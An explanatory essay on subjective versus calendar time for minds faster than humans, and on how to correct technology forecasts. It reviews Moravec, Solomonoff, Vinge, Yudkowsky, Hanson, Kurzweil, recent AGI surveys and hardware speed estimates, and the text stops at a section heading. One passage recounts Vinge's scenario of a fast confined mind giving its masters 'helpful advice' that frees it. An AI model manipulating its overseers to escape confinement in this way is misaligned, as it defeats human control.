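# Subjective time and physical time: how to judge technology timelines when the minds doing the work think faster than people

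## Two clocks: thinking time and calendar time

A technology timeline is an estimate of how long the world will wait for a technology, and forecasters nearly always give it in years. They might say that one technology is "20 years away" and another "2000 years away". Such estimates assume that the researchers who solve the remaining problems will think at human speed. Forecasters rarely state this assumption because, for most of history, they had no reason to. It fails if the research passes to minds on faster hardware, whether AI systems or computer copies of human brains. Such minds could do a year's reasoning in less than a year, perhaps far less, so calendar time would be a poor measure of how much thinking had taken place.

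Work done by minds that think faster than people has to be tracked on two clocks. Physical time is what ordinary clocks and calendars measure. Subjective time is the amount of thinking done, measured by how long a human would need for the same sequence of thoughts. If an engineer would need a week to think through the design of a bridge, and a machine goes through the same reasoning in a day, then one day of physical time and seven days of subjective time have passed. The speedup, written s, is subjective time divided by physical time, which here is 7. At s = 100, the machine would do 100 human days of thinking in one physical day.

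The machine in this example is faster than the engineer but no cleverer. It arrives at the same design, mistakes included, six days earlier. Seven engineers working for one day would not do the same job, even though they put in a week of labour between them, because each day's thinking builds on the previous day's. The speedup also doesn't shorten processes in the outside world. If the design depends on a soil test that takes a laboratory three days, the machine also has to wait three days, or 21 subjective days.

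How large s can be depends heavily on the substrate, the physical material a mind runs on. Human minds run on neurons, and computers run on silicon chips, whose parts switch far faster. The comparison with a human's time is exact for an emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think as it did, because its thoughts are human thoughts. The comparison is looser for an AI system of some other design. Such a system may reach the engineer's result by a route no engineer would take, and the time a human would need is then an estimate.

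Subjective time here measures how much thinking is done, so it applies even to a machine with no inner life. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a similar phrase, "subjective rate of time", for a sped-up mind that they suppose to be sentient. They ask whether its prison sentence or its pain should be measured by its own clock or by ours. How long an experience feels, and how much that matters morally, are separate questions from how soon a research programme finishes.

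### Two errors

Reading a forecast only in calendar time can lead to two mistakes. The first is to dismiss a technology as irrelevant to anyone now alive because its quoted timeline is long. The quoted timeline is the number of years a forecaster gives before any correction for faster minds. A technology quoted at 2000 years may be only a few years away if most of those years are thinking time and the thinkers run a thousand times faster than people.

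The other mistake is to dismiss a period of physical time because it is short. A ministry that expects six months between the first AI system able to do research and some dangerous invention may conclude that little can happen in between. At s = 100, those six months allow 50 years of thought, which leaves time for discoveries and for working out a defence.

A third mistake would be to divide every forecast by s and make no further adjustment. The soil test still takes three days however fast the researchers think, and developing some technologies consists largely of tests like it.

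### How the idea developed

The roboticist Hans Moravec had the central idea, that a mind could run faster than a human brain, by the late 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) describes a surgeon who replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, about 100 neurons at a time, until the whole mind runs on a computer. The computer has a speed control, which starts at "slow" so that the simulation stays in step with what is left of the brain. Once the brain is gone, the patient turns the control to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster than before. Moravec regarded this as a minor first step and was more interested in copying and merging minds.

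A decade later, Moravec took the speed control more seriously in *After Life* (1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*. While a dropped object was still falling, he writes, a person sped up a thousandfold could research the pros and cons of catching it. The same person could learn the theory of how a broken machine works before touching it. A month would feel like about 83 years, which Moravec rounds to a century. He adds that boredom might incapacitate a human mind at that speed, so one of the first changes its owner would make is to make it slower to get bored.

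Both texts forecast when machines will match people, but neither uses the speed control to calculate how soon later inventions would follow. The idea that machine researchers could speed up invention was already in circulation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky credit its classic statement to I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines, and Moravec's 1978 essay also describes machines engineering their own successors. Ray Solomonoff, known for his mathematical theory of inductive inference, turned the idea into a quantitative model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the pace of this improvement depends on how many computer scientists are at work. If as many artificial researchers joined the human ones, the cost would halve every two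 years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial researchers, who would lower the cost further.

Solomonoff put the loop into two equations. Let c be the size of the research community and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows with spending and with how much each dollar buys. In the second, computing improves in proportion to the size of the community, and A = (ln 2)/4 sets the starting pace at one doubling every four years. Combining the two gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because growth depends on the square of c, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive R. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the community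 reaches infinite size in under five years. At a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, but he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To show what that would mean, he listed the main inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, from relativity and the aeroplane to the laser and the digital computer, and asked the reader to imagine them all arriving in one year. Few people would expect so much in a single year, which illustrates the second error.

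In Solomonoff's equations, the number of researchers grows but no single mind gets faster, though later writers often credit him with the first argument for a "speed explosion". A community a hundred times as large does a century's work in a year only if the work divides neatly among its members, which a speedup of 100 would not require. In an afterword, Solomonoff named two possible errors in his estimates, which he expected to partly cancel out. His figure for the cost of human-level hardware might have been too low by a factor of 3 to 10. But he had probably also overestimated the size of machine needed to match the whole community. The parts of one large machine would share knowledge much better than separate people do, so output would rise faster than size.

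Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought molecular nanotechnology to general readers, applied the idea of faster thinking to engineering. It described AI systems on very fast hardware doing design work faster than any human team could.

The best-known early version of the distinction between faster and better minds comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) was answering Drexler's suggestion that people could keep superhuman machines safely confined. He described a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called a mind that is human-level but faster "weakly superhuman". A "strongly" superhuman mind would also think better.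 Vinge expected that difference to matter more, but he noted that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind.

The same essay contains an early warning against the first error. Vinge thought that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably come within the next century. He did not separate the thinking time from the rest of the million years, and he assumed strong superhumanity as well as weak, so his remark is a prediction and offers no method for correcting a forecast.

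The shortest version of the argument appeared in November 1996 on Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) reinterpreted the rule that computer power doubles every two years to mean every two subjective years. Once the researchers are computer programs, each doubling of computer power also doubles their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four. Computer power would therefore become infinite four years after machine researchers matched human ones.

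The economist Robin Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument for a doubling every two subjective years (Hanson, 1996). The second objection is serious because the historical rule describes a whole industry over two calendar years. Engineers spent that time building factories and running tests as well as thinking, so the rule doesn't show that thought alone set the pace. Earlier in the exchange, Hanson had also suggested that each improvement might be so much harder than the last that smarter beings would take longer to make it.

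Within two years, Yudkowsky partly backed away from the doubling argument, which had also appeared in his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. In a further post to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) described it as an illustration of explosive growth that was never meant as a technical case. He wrote that the scenario was not plausible because nothing justified an endless run of doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it pessimistic on balance, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed.

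Hanson doubted the runaway, but he took fast minds seriously. Much of his work on the future deals with emulations and the economy they would create. In a passage in the essay *Pattern Identity*, he considers what happens when a sped-up emulation wants a body. A full-sized body would be maddeningly slow for it, so Hanson proposes a human shape 7 millimetres tall, roughly 260 times shorter than a person and moving 260 times as fast. Such a body would consume 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air, and might do better under water. The doubling argument passed over the engineering problem this example addresses, which is how to make a fast mind's physical actions keep up with its thinking.

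Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its common name, "speed superintelligence", and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it a category in its own right. He defined it as an intellect that can do what a human intellect can do, but much faster. His earlier definition of superintelligence, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), left little room for this because it required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The simplest example of speed superintelligence is an emulation on fast hardware. The blogger Milan reproduces the central passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a human friend drops a teacup, the emulation watches it fall towards the carpet over several hours, with time to order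 a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

The teacup example descends from Moravec's dropped object, by way of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of a falling coffee mug seen by a mind running a thousand times faster. A cup takes a little under half a second to fall one metre, and 10,000 times that is about an hour and a quarter, so "several hours" overstates it. The thesis example is more accurate, since four years divided by 10,000 is three and a half hours.

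### From a quoted number to a corrected one

These writers supply the idea of a speedup and some of the objections to it. Using that idea to correct a forecast takes six steps.

1. Read the number. "20 years" may count years of research at today's effort, or years until a product is on sale, or it may be a polite way of saying that nobody knows.
2. Estimate the speedup, either from the hardware or by timing the AI systems that exist.
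3. Convert. Dividing years of thought by s gives the physical time they would take, and multiplying a physical period by s gives the thought it could hold.
4. Subtract the waiting. Experiments, construction, growth, shipping, trials and approvals make up the waiting time, which faster thought does not shorten by itself. Only the rest of the quoted timeline, its thinking share, should go through the division in step 3.
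5. Ask what the extra thought buys. A thousand more years of reasoning may solve a problem, or may circle it for want of data or of a better kind of mind.
6. Check the result against the record of what AI systems have done so far, and how long people had expected it to take.

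## Reading the number: what "20 years away" counts

A forecaster who says a technology is 20 years away is counting calendar years, but the pace of invention depends on how many people work on the problem, how much money they have, how good their tools are and how fast they think. The forecast holds only as long as the forecaster's assumptions about these factors do, so a reader has to work out those assumptions before correcting the number.

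What a forecast in years means depends mostly on who will do the work, how many of them there will be, and how fast they will think. Suppose a battery researcher says that a new kind of cell is 20 years away, thinking of the thousand or so specialists now in the field. If their number stays the same, the forecast amounts to about 20,000 researcher-years of work. If the researcher expects the field to grow by 5% a year, it amounts to about 33,000, though the forecast is still 20 years. The researcher doesn't mention thinking speed because all the specialists are human. If fast machines took over the work, the forecast would no longer describe the project actually under way.

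Money and tools need the same check, since a forecast may assume a flat budget or depend on an instrument that nobody has built yet. Some forecasters won't be able to answer any of these questions, probably because their number isn't based on a plan of work.

### Moore's law with faster engineers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, usually given as 18 months or two years. It is probably the best-known curve in technology forecasting, and it gives the pace of the work in calendar time.

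Around 2001, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was showing audiences a chart of this trend. It showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then becoming a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all at the historical rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil whether it made sense to extend the human trend past the point where such powerful minds existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his position since.

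Kurzweil treated the curve as the basic fact and machine intelligence as what keeps it on schedule. Yudkowsky sees the curve as a by-product of engineers working through increasingly hard problems. In his view, a doubling every 18 months is how fast human engineers happened to make progress, so faster engineers should solve the same problems sooner.

Yudkowsky then takes this to its naive extreme, which is the doubling series from the 1996 mailing-list post with 18 months in place of two years. The engineers run on the computers they design, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

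18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Computer speed becomes infinite at month 36. The series makes the engineers wait for a complete doubling before they move to new hardware. In a smooth version, they benefit from every small improvement at once. Let t be physical time and y the engineers' subjective time, and choose the unit of time so that computer speed is e^y. Subjective time then passes at the current speed of the computers:

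dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(c − t), where the starting point fixes the constant c, so the speed is dy/dt = 1/(c − t). As t approaches c, the speed goes to infinity. If the engineers start at human speed, c is one unit of time, or 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months. The smooth version therefore reaches infinity about ten months before the stepwise one.

| Speed of the engineers | Month reached, in steps | Month reached, smoothly |
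|---|---|---|
| 2 × human | 18 | 13 |
| 4 × human | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 × human | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 1,024 × human | just under 36 | just under 26 |

Nobody should take either column literally. Yudkowsky doubted that a real curve would have even roughly this shape before it ran into physical limits. Like the 1996 version, the model treats the whole doubling time as thinking. It also depends on each new generation of chips making a mind faster. Yudkowsky notes elsewhere in the same work that the trend in serial processor speed, the rate at which a chip gets through steps that depend on one another, broke down in 2004. Transistor counts kept rising, but that mainly lets a chip do more steps at once.

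A further problem is that human engineers kept up the historical pace of Moore's law by putting in more and more effort. Yudkowsky points out that Intel spent exponentially growing amounts of money and researcher time on successive generations of chips. The 18-month figure therefore depends on a growing workforce, which the series does not include.

Suppose each doubling takes r times as much thinking as the one before. The series then sums to 18/(1 − r/2) months, as long as r is less than 2. With r = 1, the answer is the original 36 months, and with r = 1.5 it is 72. At r = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes 18 months for ever, as in Kurzweil's chart. Kurzweil replied that something like this might happen, with Moore's law getting harder at the same rate as the superintelligence got better at solving problems. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect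 such a coincidence, especially one that began just as AIs took over the research. The value of r depends on the returns to research effort, which a later section examines.

The argument still supports a claim about direction. If chips improve at a certain rate while their designers think at constant speed, they should improve faster when the designers speed up too. By 2013, Yudkowsky expected software improvements, rather than faster hardware, to drive the process. In the scenario he thought typical, an AI improves its own software on computers it already has or can rent, without waiting for new chip factories. He ranked better-designed minds above faster or larger ones, and ranked simply having more minds last.

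### Trusting the curve or its causes

The disagreement over Kurzweil's chart is part of a wider dispute about forecasting. One camp takes what psychologists call the outside view, predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping give more accurate answers if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture the trips they still have to make. Picturing the trips in more detail makes their predictions more optimistic and less accurate.

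Robin Hanson, who had answered the doubling argument in 1996, became the main defender of the outside view in this debate. In blog posts from 2008 that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson counts perhaps four times when growth jumped to a much faster rate: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Judging by the gaps between them, another jump would be well overdue within a century, and the economy would then double every week to month. Hanson distrusted explanations built on quantities that nobody measures, such as the "difficulty" of the next chip. He thought new concepts like these should first prove useful on familiar problems, and that the far future is the worst place to try them out.

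Yudkowsky's side of the dispute borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down, economists observed that lower unemployment went with higher inflation, a trade-off called the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve gave up this effort in order to reduce unemployment, employers and employees came to expect inflation, and the curve moved. Lucas concluded in 1976 that a measured regularity can fail once somebody changes the conditions that produced it. Forecasting what happens after such a change requires modeling the underlying causes. All the data behind Moore's law come from human engineers, so the law is open to the same criticism.

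Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times as fast as people. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and as much as fits between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to design their next computer. The example works because it is so extreme, and it covers only the thinking part of the job. We can't conclude much from it about engineers who think three times as fast as people and spend half their time waiting for a factory.

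Both methods have serious weaknesses. The outside view has no rule for choosing similar cases, and different choices lead to very different forecasts. Kurzweil compares the arrival of superhuman AI to the history of Moore's law, Hanson compares it to the rise of farming and industry, and one online commenter compares it to earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which turned out false. Models of underlying causes are hard to fit to a small amount of data, and Yudkowsky concedes that curves nobody can observe directly leave a lot of room for error. He claims to know only that the effect of faster and better minds points "way up", whereas Hanson gives doubling times.

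For reading a timeline, though, the two positions are closer than they look. The world economy has been doubling roughly every 15 years. If it doubled every month, it would be growing about 180 times as fast. So Hanson, who trusts measured curves, also expects the present pace to break. Neither position supports leaving "20 years" unchanged if machines take over the work. A measured curve is a good guide as long as people are doing the research. Once faster minds do it, the date should move closer, and how much closer has to be estimated from their speed and the waiting they cannot avoid, which the old curve doesn't measure.

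### Years as a unit of progress

Some forecasters already use "years" to mean an amount of progress. The best-known example is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". Kurzweil tells of a Nobel laureate who said on a panel that self-replicating nanometre-scale machines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that a hundred years was a fair estimate of the technical work involved, but said that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the world would finish the work in 25 calendar years.

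Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end reproduces both figures. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and half of the third as another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25 calendar years. Ten decades counted this way add up to 20,460 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly instead, 100 years of progress takes about 30 calendar years, and the century contains just under 15,000 years of progress.

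Kurzweil was right to ask what the panelist's hundred years consisted of, and to treat them as a quantity of work. His conversion of that work into 25 calendar years is weaker. A clock can measure physical time, and subjective time at least has a human thinker as its standard, but no instrument measures progress. Yudkowsky found it extremely questionable whether the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If it didn't, the rate of progress was not doubling every decade. Kurzweil's 25 years have now passed, and the self-replicating machines have not appeared.

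The same essay also makes a conversion based on fast minds. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster, so that one year "would be like a millennium". When they become a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour brings a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so the result comes from speed alone and adds nothing for the extra intelligence or the number of scientists. The conversion also treats a century of thinking as a century of progress, which holds only if the scientists never have to wait for anything.

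Progress can speed up a great deal even when nobody thinks any faster. According to Kurzweil, the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more than the whole of the nineteenth. Suppose a forecaster in 1600 is given a list of everything people will invent by 1920, and estimates how long it will take at the pace of the time, which for simplicity we can take to be the average from 900 to 1800. At that pace, the inventions made by 1800 would take two centuries, those of the nineteenth century at least nine more, and those of 1900 to 1920 at least another nine. The forecaster would estimate at least 2000 years, but it actually took 320.

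This forecaster is invented, and Kurzweil's comparisons between centuries are impressions. There is better evidence that progress sped up, since Yudkowsky notes that economic output was also growing in 1600 but took much longer to double. Human brains stayed essentially the same over the whole period, so the speedup s was 1 throughout. The 2000 years shrank because there were more people, and more of them did research, with more money and far better tools. A quoted timeline can therefore be much too long even before any fast machine joins the work, and correcting it only for thinking speed may still give a date that is too late.

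### When the number means "I see no route"

Many very long timelines lack the list and the rate that the forecaster of 1600 had. In October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine crashed into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* ran an editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. It estimated that a machine that would really fly was "from one million to ten million years" away, but the Wright brothers flew ten weeks later.

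The editorial refers to the combined and continuous efforts of mathematicians and mechanics, but its estimate isn't based on how fast such people work. The writer guessed how long evolution would take to give wings to a bird that had none, and scaled up from there. The estimate also assumes that someone first eliminates the existing relation between the weight and the strength of materials. The writer saw no way to do this and advised that people could spend their effort more profitably elsewhere, and the estimate of millions of years expresses that opinion.

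Working closely on a problem does not always help people predict when it will be solved. Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years after that prediction. Wilbur knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive, but he made the prediction after a season of disappointing glider trials, when he couldn't yet see which change to the wings would fix the problem.

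Dividing numbers like these by a speedup produces nonsense. Ten million years at s = 1000 comes to 10,000 years, whereas the Wrights needed ten weeks at s = 1. "2000 years" is often the same kind of number. People who offer it can rarely list the steps in between or say which of them a larger budget would shorten. When they can't, it is safer to read the number as "unknown", with a wide range that includes both soon and never. The flying-machine editorial doesn't show that a technology is near whenever somebody calls it remote. The editorial is famous because it was wrong so quickly, and plenty of other things that people dismissed in 1903 still don't exist.

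### A current survey: AGI in 2050

Surveys with carefully worded questions are easier to interpret, though they can leave out the same information. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert on a standing panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047.

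The definition behind those dates is demanding. The system must be on sale to the public, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date is the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, assuming they agree before 2100. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%, which, combined with the dates, implies a chance of only about 40% by 2050. The range is wide, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

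The published question does not specify human researchers or mention AI systems that help build their successors, so each panelist could include that help or leave it out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes an earlier round of questions about this kind of help, so many panelists must have thought about it. The median of 2050 therefore combines forecasts based on different workforces. Dividing the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 by a speedup would be a mistake, because some panelists' forecasts already include one.

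The panel's shorter-range forecasts have tended to be too slow. In the earlier round, held in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although on a set of only 15 problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the panel's first results, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel. Todd scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress and found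 that superforecasters and the general public had been furthest behind. Leaving out research done by AI would make forecasts too slow, but so would several other mistakes, and we can't tell from the scores which ones the forecasters made.

A forecast from November 2026 does specify the workforce. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from estimates by the evaluation group METR and calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This figure covers the whole development process, including computers and experiments, so it does not measure s. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is closer to the panel's AGI,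 they give a 35 to 65% chance before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

Most of the gap between 2027 and 2050 seems to come from how much work the two groups think is left, rather than from how they model AI researchers. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, the superhuman researcher arrived in July or September 2027. Their full model, in which automation keeps speeding up the research, gave a median of February 2027. That is only five to seven months earlier, and part of the difference comes from the full model's higher estimate of how good AI already is at research. The two groups are also forecasting somewhat different things, and Lifland and colleagues had six months of newer evidence.

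## Estimating the speedup from hardware: neurons and chips

Anyone correcting a forecast needs a separate estimate of the speedup s, because a date such as 2050 doesn't indicate how fast the forecasters expected the researchers to think. One way to estimate s is from physics. Brains and chips both pass signals between small switching parts, and scientists know roughly how fast each kind of part switches. Comparing these speeds gives speedups from 10,000 to several million, though critics doubt that such numbers have much to do with thinking.

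### The million-fold figure

A neuron communicates by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre to other neurons. An active neuron fires roughly 2 to 200 times a second, and its pulses travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, depending on the fibre. A computer chip's internal clock ticks about a billion times a second (1 gigahertz). Signals move along the chip's wires at more than half the speed of light, or at least 150 million metres a second.

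A chip that ticks a billion times a second ticks 5 million times between two spikes of a fast neuron, which fires 200 times a second. An electronic signal moving at 150 million metres a second is 1.5 million times as fast as a signal in a fast nerve fibre, which moves at 100 metres a second. The claim that a mind on silicon could think a million times as fast as a person comes from these two ratios, both of which exceed a million. Yudkowsky (2008) used this figure in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. At that speed, a mind would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week of physical time.

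The estimated speedup depends on which property of neurons we compare with the chip's clock speed. The speed of a chain of thought depends on how long a signal takes to get from one neuron to the next. That delay is about a millisecond, or a million ticks of a chip that ticks a billion times a second, however rarely the neurons fire. It would be a mistake to use the average firing rate instead, which is low because most neurons are silent most of the time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that the average neuron in the human brain fires 0.1 to 2 times a second, and that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second. Dividing a billion by 0.16 would give a speedup of six billion.

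### The hundred-step rule

Slow neurons also limit how many sequential steps a quick thought can contain. Yudkowsky cites a rule of thumb from Feldman and Ballard (1982) that anything a person does in about a second can take at most a hundred sequential steps, because neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, reached the same number in *Brain limits* (1989) from the delay at synapses, the junctions between neurons. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays the signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in a row. Billions of neurons may be active at each step, so the total computation can still be enormous.

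Processors carry out sequential steps much faster than brains do. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about a trillion remarks long. A processor from 2013 carries out about a hundred trillion sequential operations in one day. A brain that takes 100 sequential steps a second takes about 250 billion in 80 years, and the processor carries out that many in about four minutes.

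The rule helps the case for fast minds, because a machine that copied the brain's method would need only a hundred steps for each subjective second, provided that it had enough hardware to do all the work within a step in parallel. Its speedup would then depend on how long each step takes. The million-fold figure assumes that a step takes a single tick, which is the most optimistic assumption possible.

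### Allowing 1,000 ticks for each spike

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more cautious assumption in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They compare a neuron that fires 100 times a second with a transistor, the basic switch in a chip, that can switch a billion times a second, or 10 million times per spike. They then suppose that the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, which leaves a 10,000-fold speedup.

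A page on the book's website, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains the 1,000. In the crudest model of a brain, every neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits compute which neurons will fire next. Such a device would run at the full speed of its transistors, but it would probably be too crude to do what a brain does, because real spikes rise and fall at different speeds, and it could not learn, because its circuits never change. So Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state and that the strength of a pulse depends on 999 interactions along its route, each of which affects the next. They consider this very generous, because although nobody knows how many steps it takes to compute whether a neuron will fire, they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in a row.

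The minimum time for a computation depends on its longest chain of dependent steps, not on the total work, because billions of transistors can switch at once. Some readers overlooked this distinction when they objected that a spike does far more work than 1,000 transistor operations, perhaps billions. A chip needs around eight ticks to multiply two numbers, so 1,000 ticks allow about 125 multiplications in sequence. If a spike turns out to involve a huge amount of computation, the machine will need more hardware, which will make it larger and hotter.

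The 10,000 figure also assumes that a step in the brain takes 10 milliseconds, the gap between spikes. With Merkle's one-millisecond delay, the same 1,000 ticks give a speedup of only 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use their figure to illustrate what physics allows and do not predict that any particular AI will run that fast.

### Whether a fast brain would overheat

Every switching operation gives off heat. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg describes Merkle's 1989 estimate. The brain has about 10 watts of usable power. A nerve signal moves along its fibre in jumps of about a millimetre, and each jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain therefore has enough power for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second, and Merkle estimated that one jump corresponds to roughly one synapse operation. If the same parts ran a million times faster, they would give off 10 million watts of heat inside the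 skull.

Physics permits much cheaper operations. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information costs at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one jump of a nerve signal costs about 1.7 million times the minimum. Suppose a machine performed a million times as many operations a second as the brain and paid the minimum price of one bit for each:

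2 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁶ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ = 6 watts

On these numbers, a brain-sized machine could run a million times as fast as a brain and stay cooler.

The calculation is fragile because it counts the energy a synapse needs to erase a single bit but leaves out the energy needed to move the signal. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain efficiency* considers how this affects the room for improvement in hardware. If the brain uses about a million times more energy than the practical limit, hardware can improve a millionfold after it matches the brain, but most of that room disappears if the brain is already close to the limit. Cannell estimates that sending a bit along an ordinary wire takes at least 0.1 electronvolts per nanometre. Over one millimetre that adds up to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about three times what the nerve uses. By this estimate, the brain's wiring wastes very little energy, and a much faster mind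 would have to send its signals by other means, such as light, or use far more power.

A machine is not limited to 10 watts, and data centres routinely draw 10 megawatts. But heat becomes a problem when designers try to pack the machine into a small space, and they have good reason to make a fast mind small.

### Erdil's objection: a tick is not a thought

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil, who worked on the economics of AI at the research organisation Epoch AI, rejected counting a chip's ticks as a way to estimate how fast an AI thinks. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, ticks about a billion times a second but completes almost nothing useful in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching data from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350.

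The basic operation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines incoming numbers with a large table of numbers the model learned in training. Small delays add up, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, which is over 6,000 clock ticks. A multiplication big enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

A typical large model has about 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications in a row. Every multiplication needs the result of the one before. The minimum time for one token is therefore

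200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

or 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 28 million ticks. The GPU can work on many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its throughput, but nobody's next token arrives any sooner.

Erdil described 50 tokens a second as not far from human reading speed. In the discussion below the post, Erdil converted it to about 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one word a second for a person typing quickly. Computers are therefore about 20 times faster than people at writing, but at least ten billion times faster at multiplying whole numbers. This is good evidence that the speed of a chip's simplest operations is a poor guide to its speed at harder work.

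Token speed can also be a misleading measure of thinking speed, because worse models usually produce tokens faster. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than the larger GPT-4, but Erdil thought GPT-4 was the faster thinker on any difficult task.

Erdil proposed comparing total computation instead of clock speeds. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 chip can do, although the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. The AI models of the day needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations to produce a token, so 10¹⁵ operations a second could run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that these models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

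This alternative is less convincing than the objection. Total computation measures throughput, and a thousand GPUs can do a thousand times as much arithmetic as one without finishing a single chain of reasoning any earlier. The estimate for the brain is also very uncertain. According to a report by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, but there is up to a 10% chance that more than 10²¹, a million times as many, are needed.

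Faster systems have come into service since Erdil's post of January 2024. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, mentions one that runs at 1,500 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras.

### How much of the 20 milliseconds is necessary

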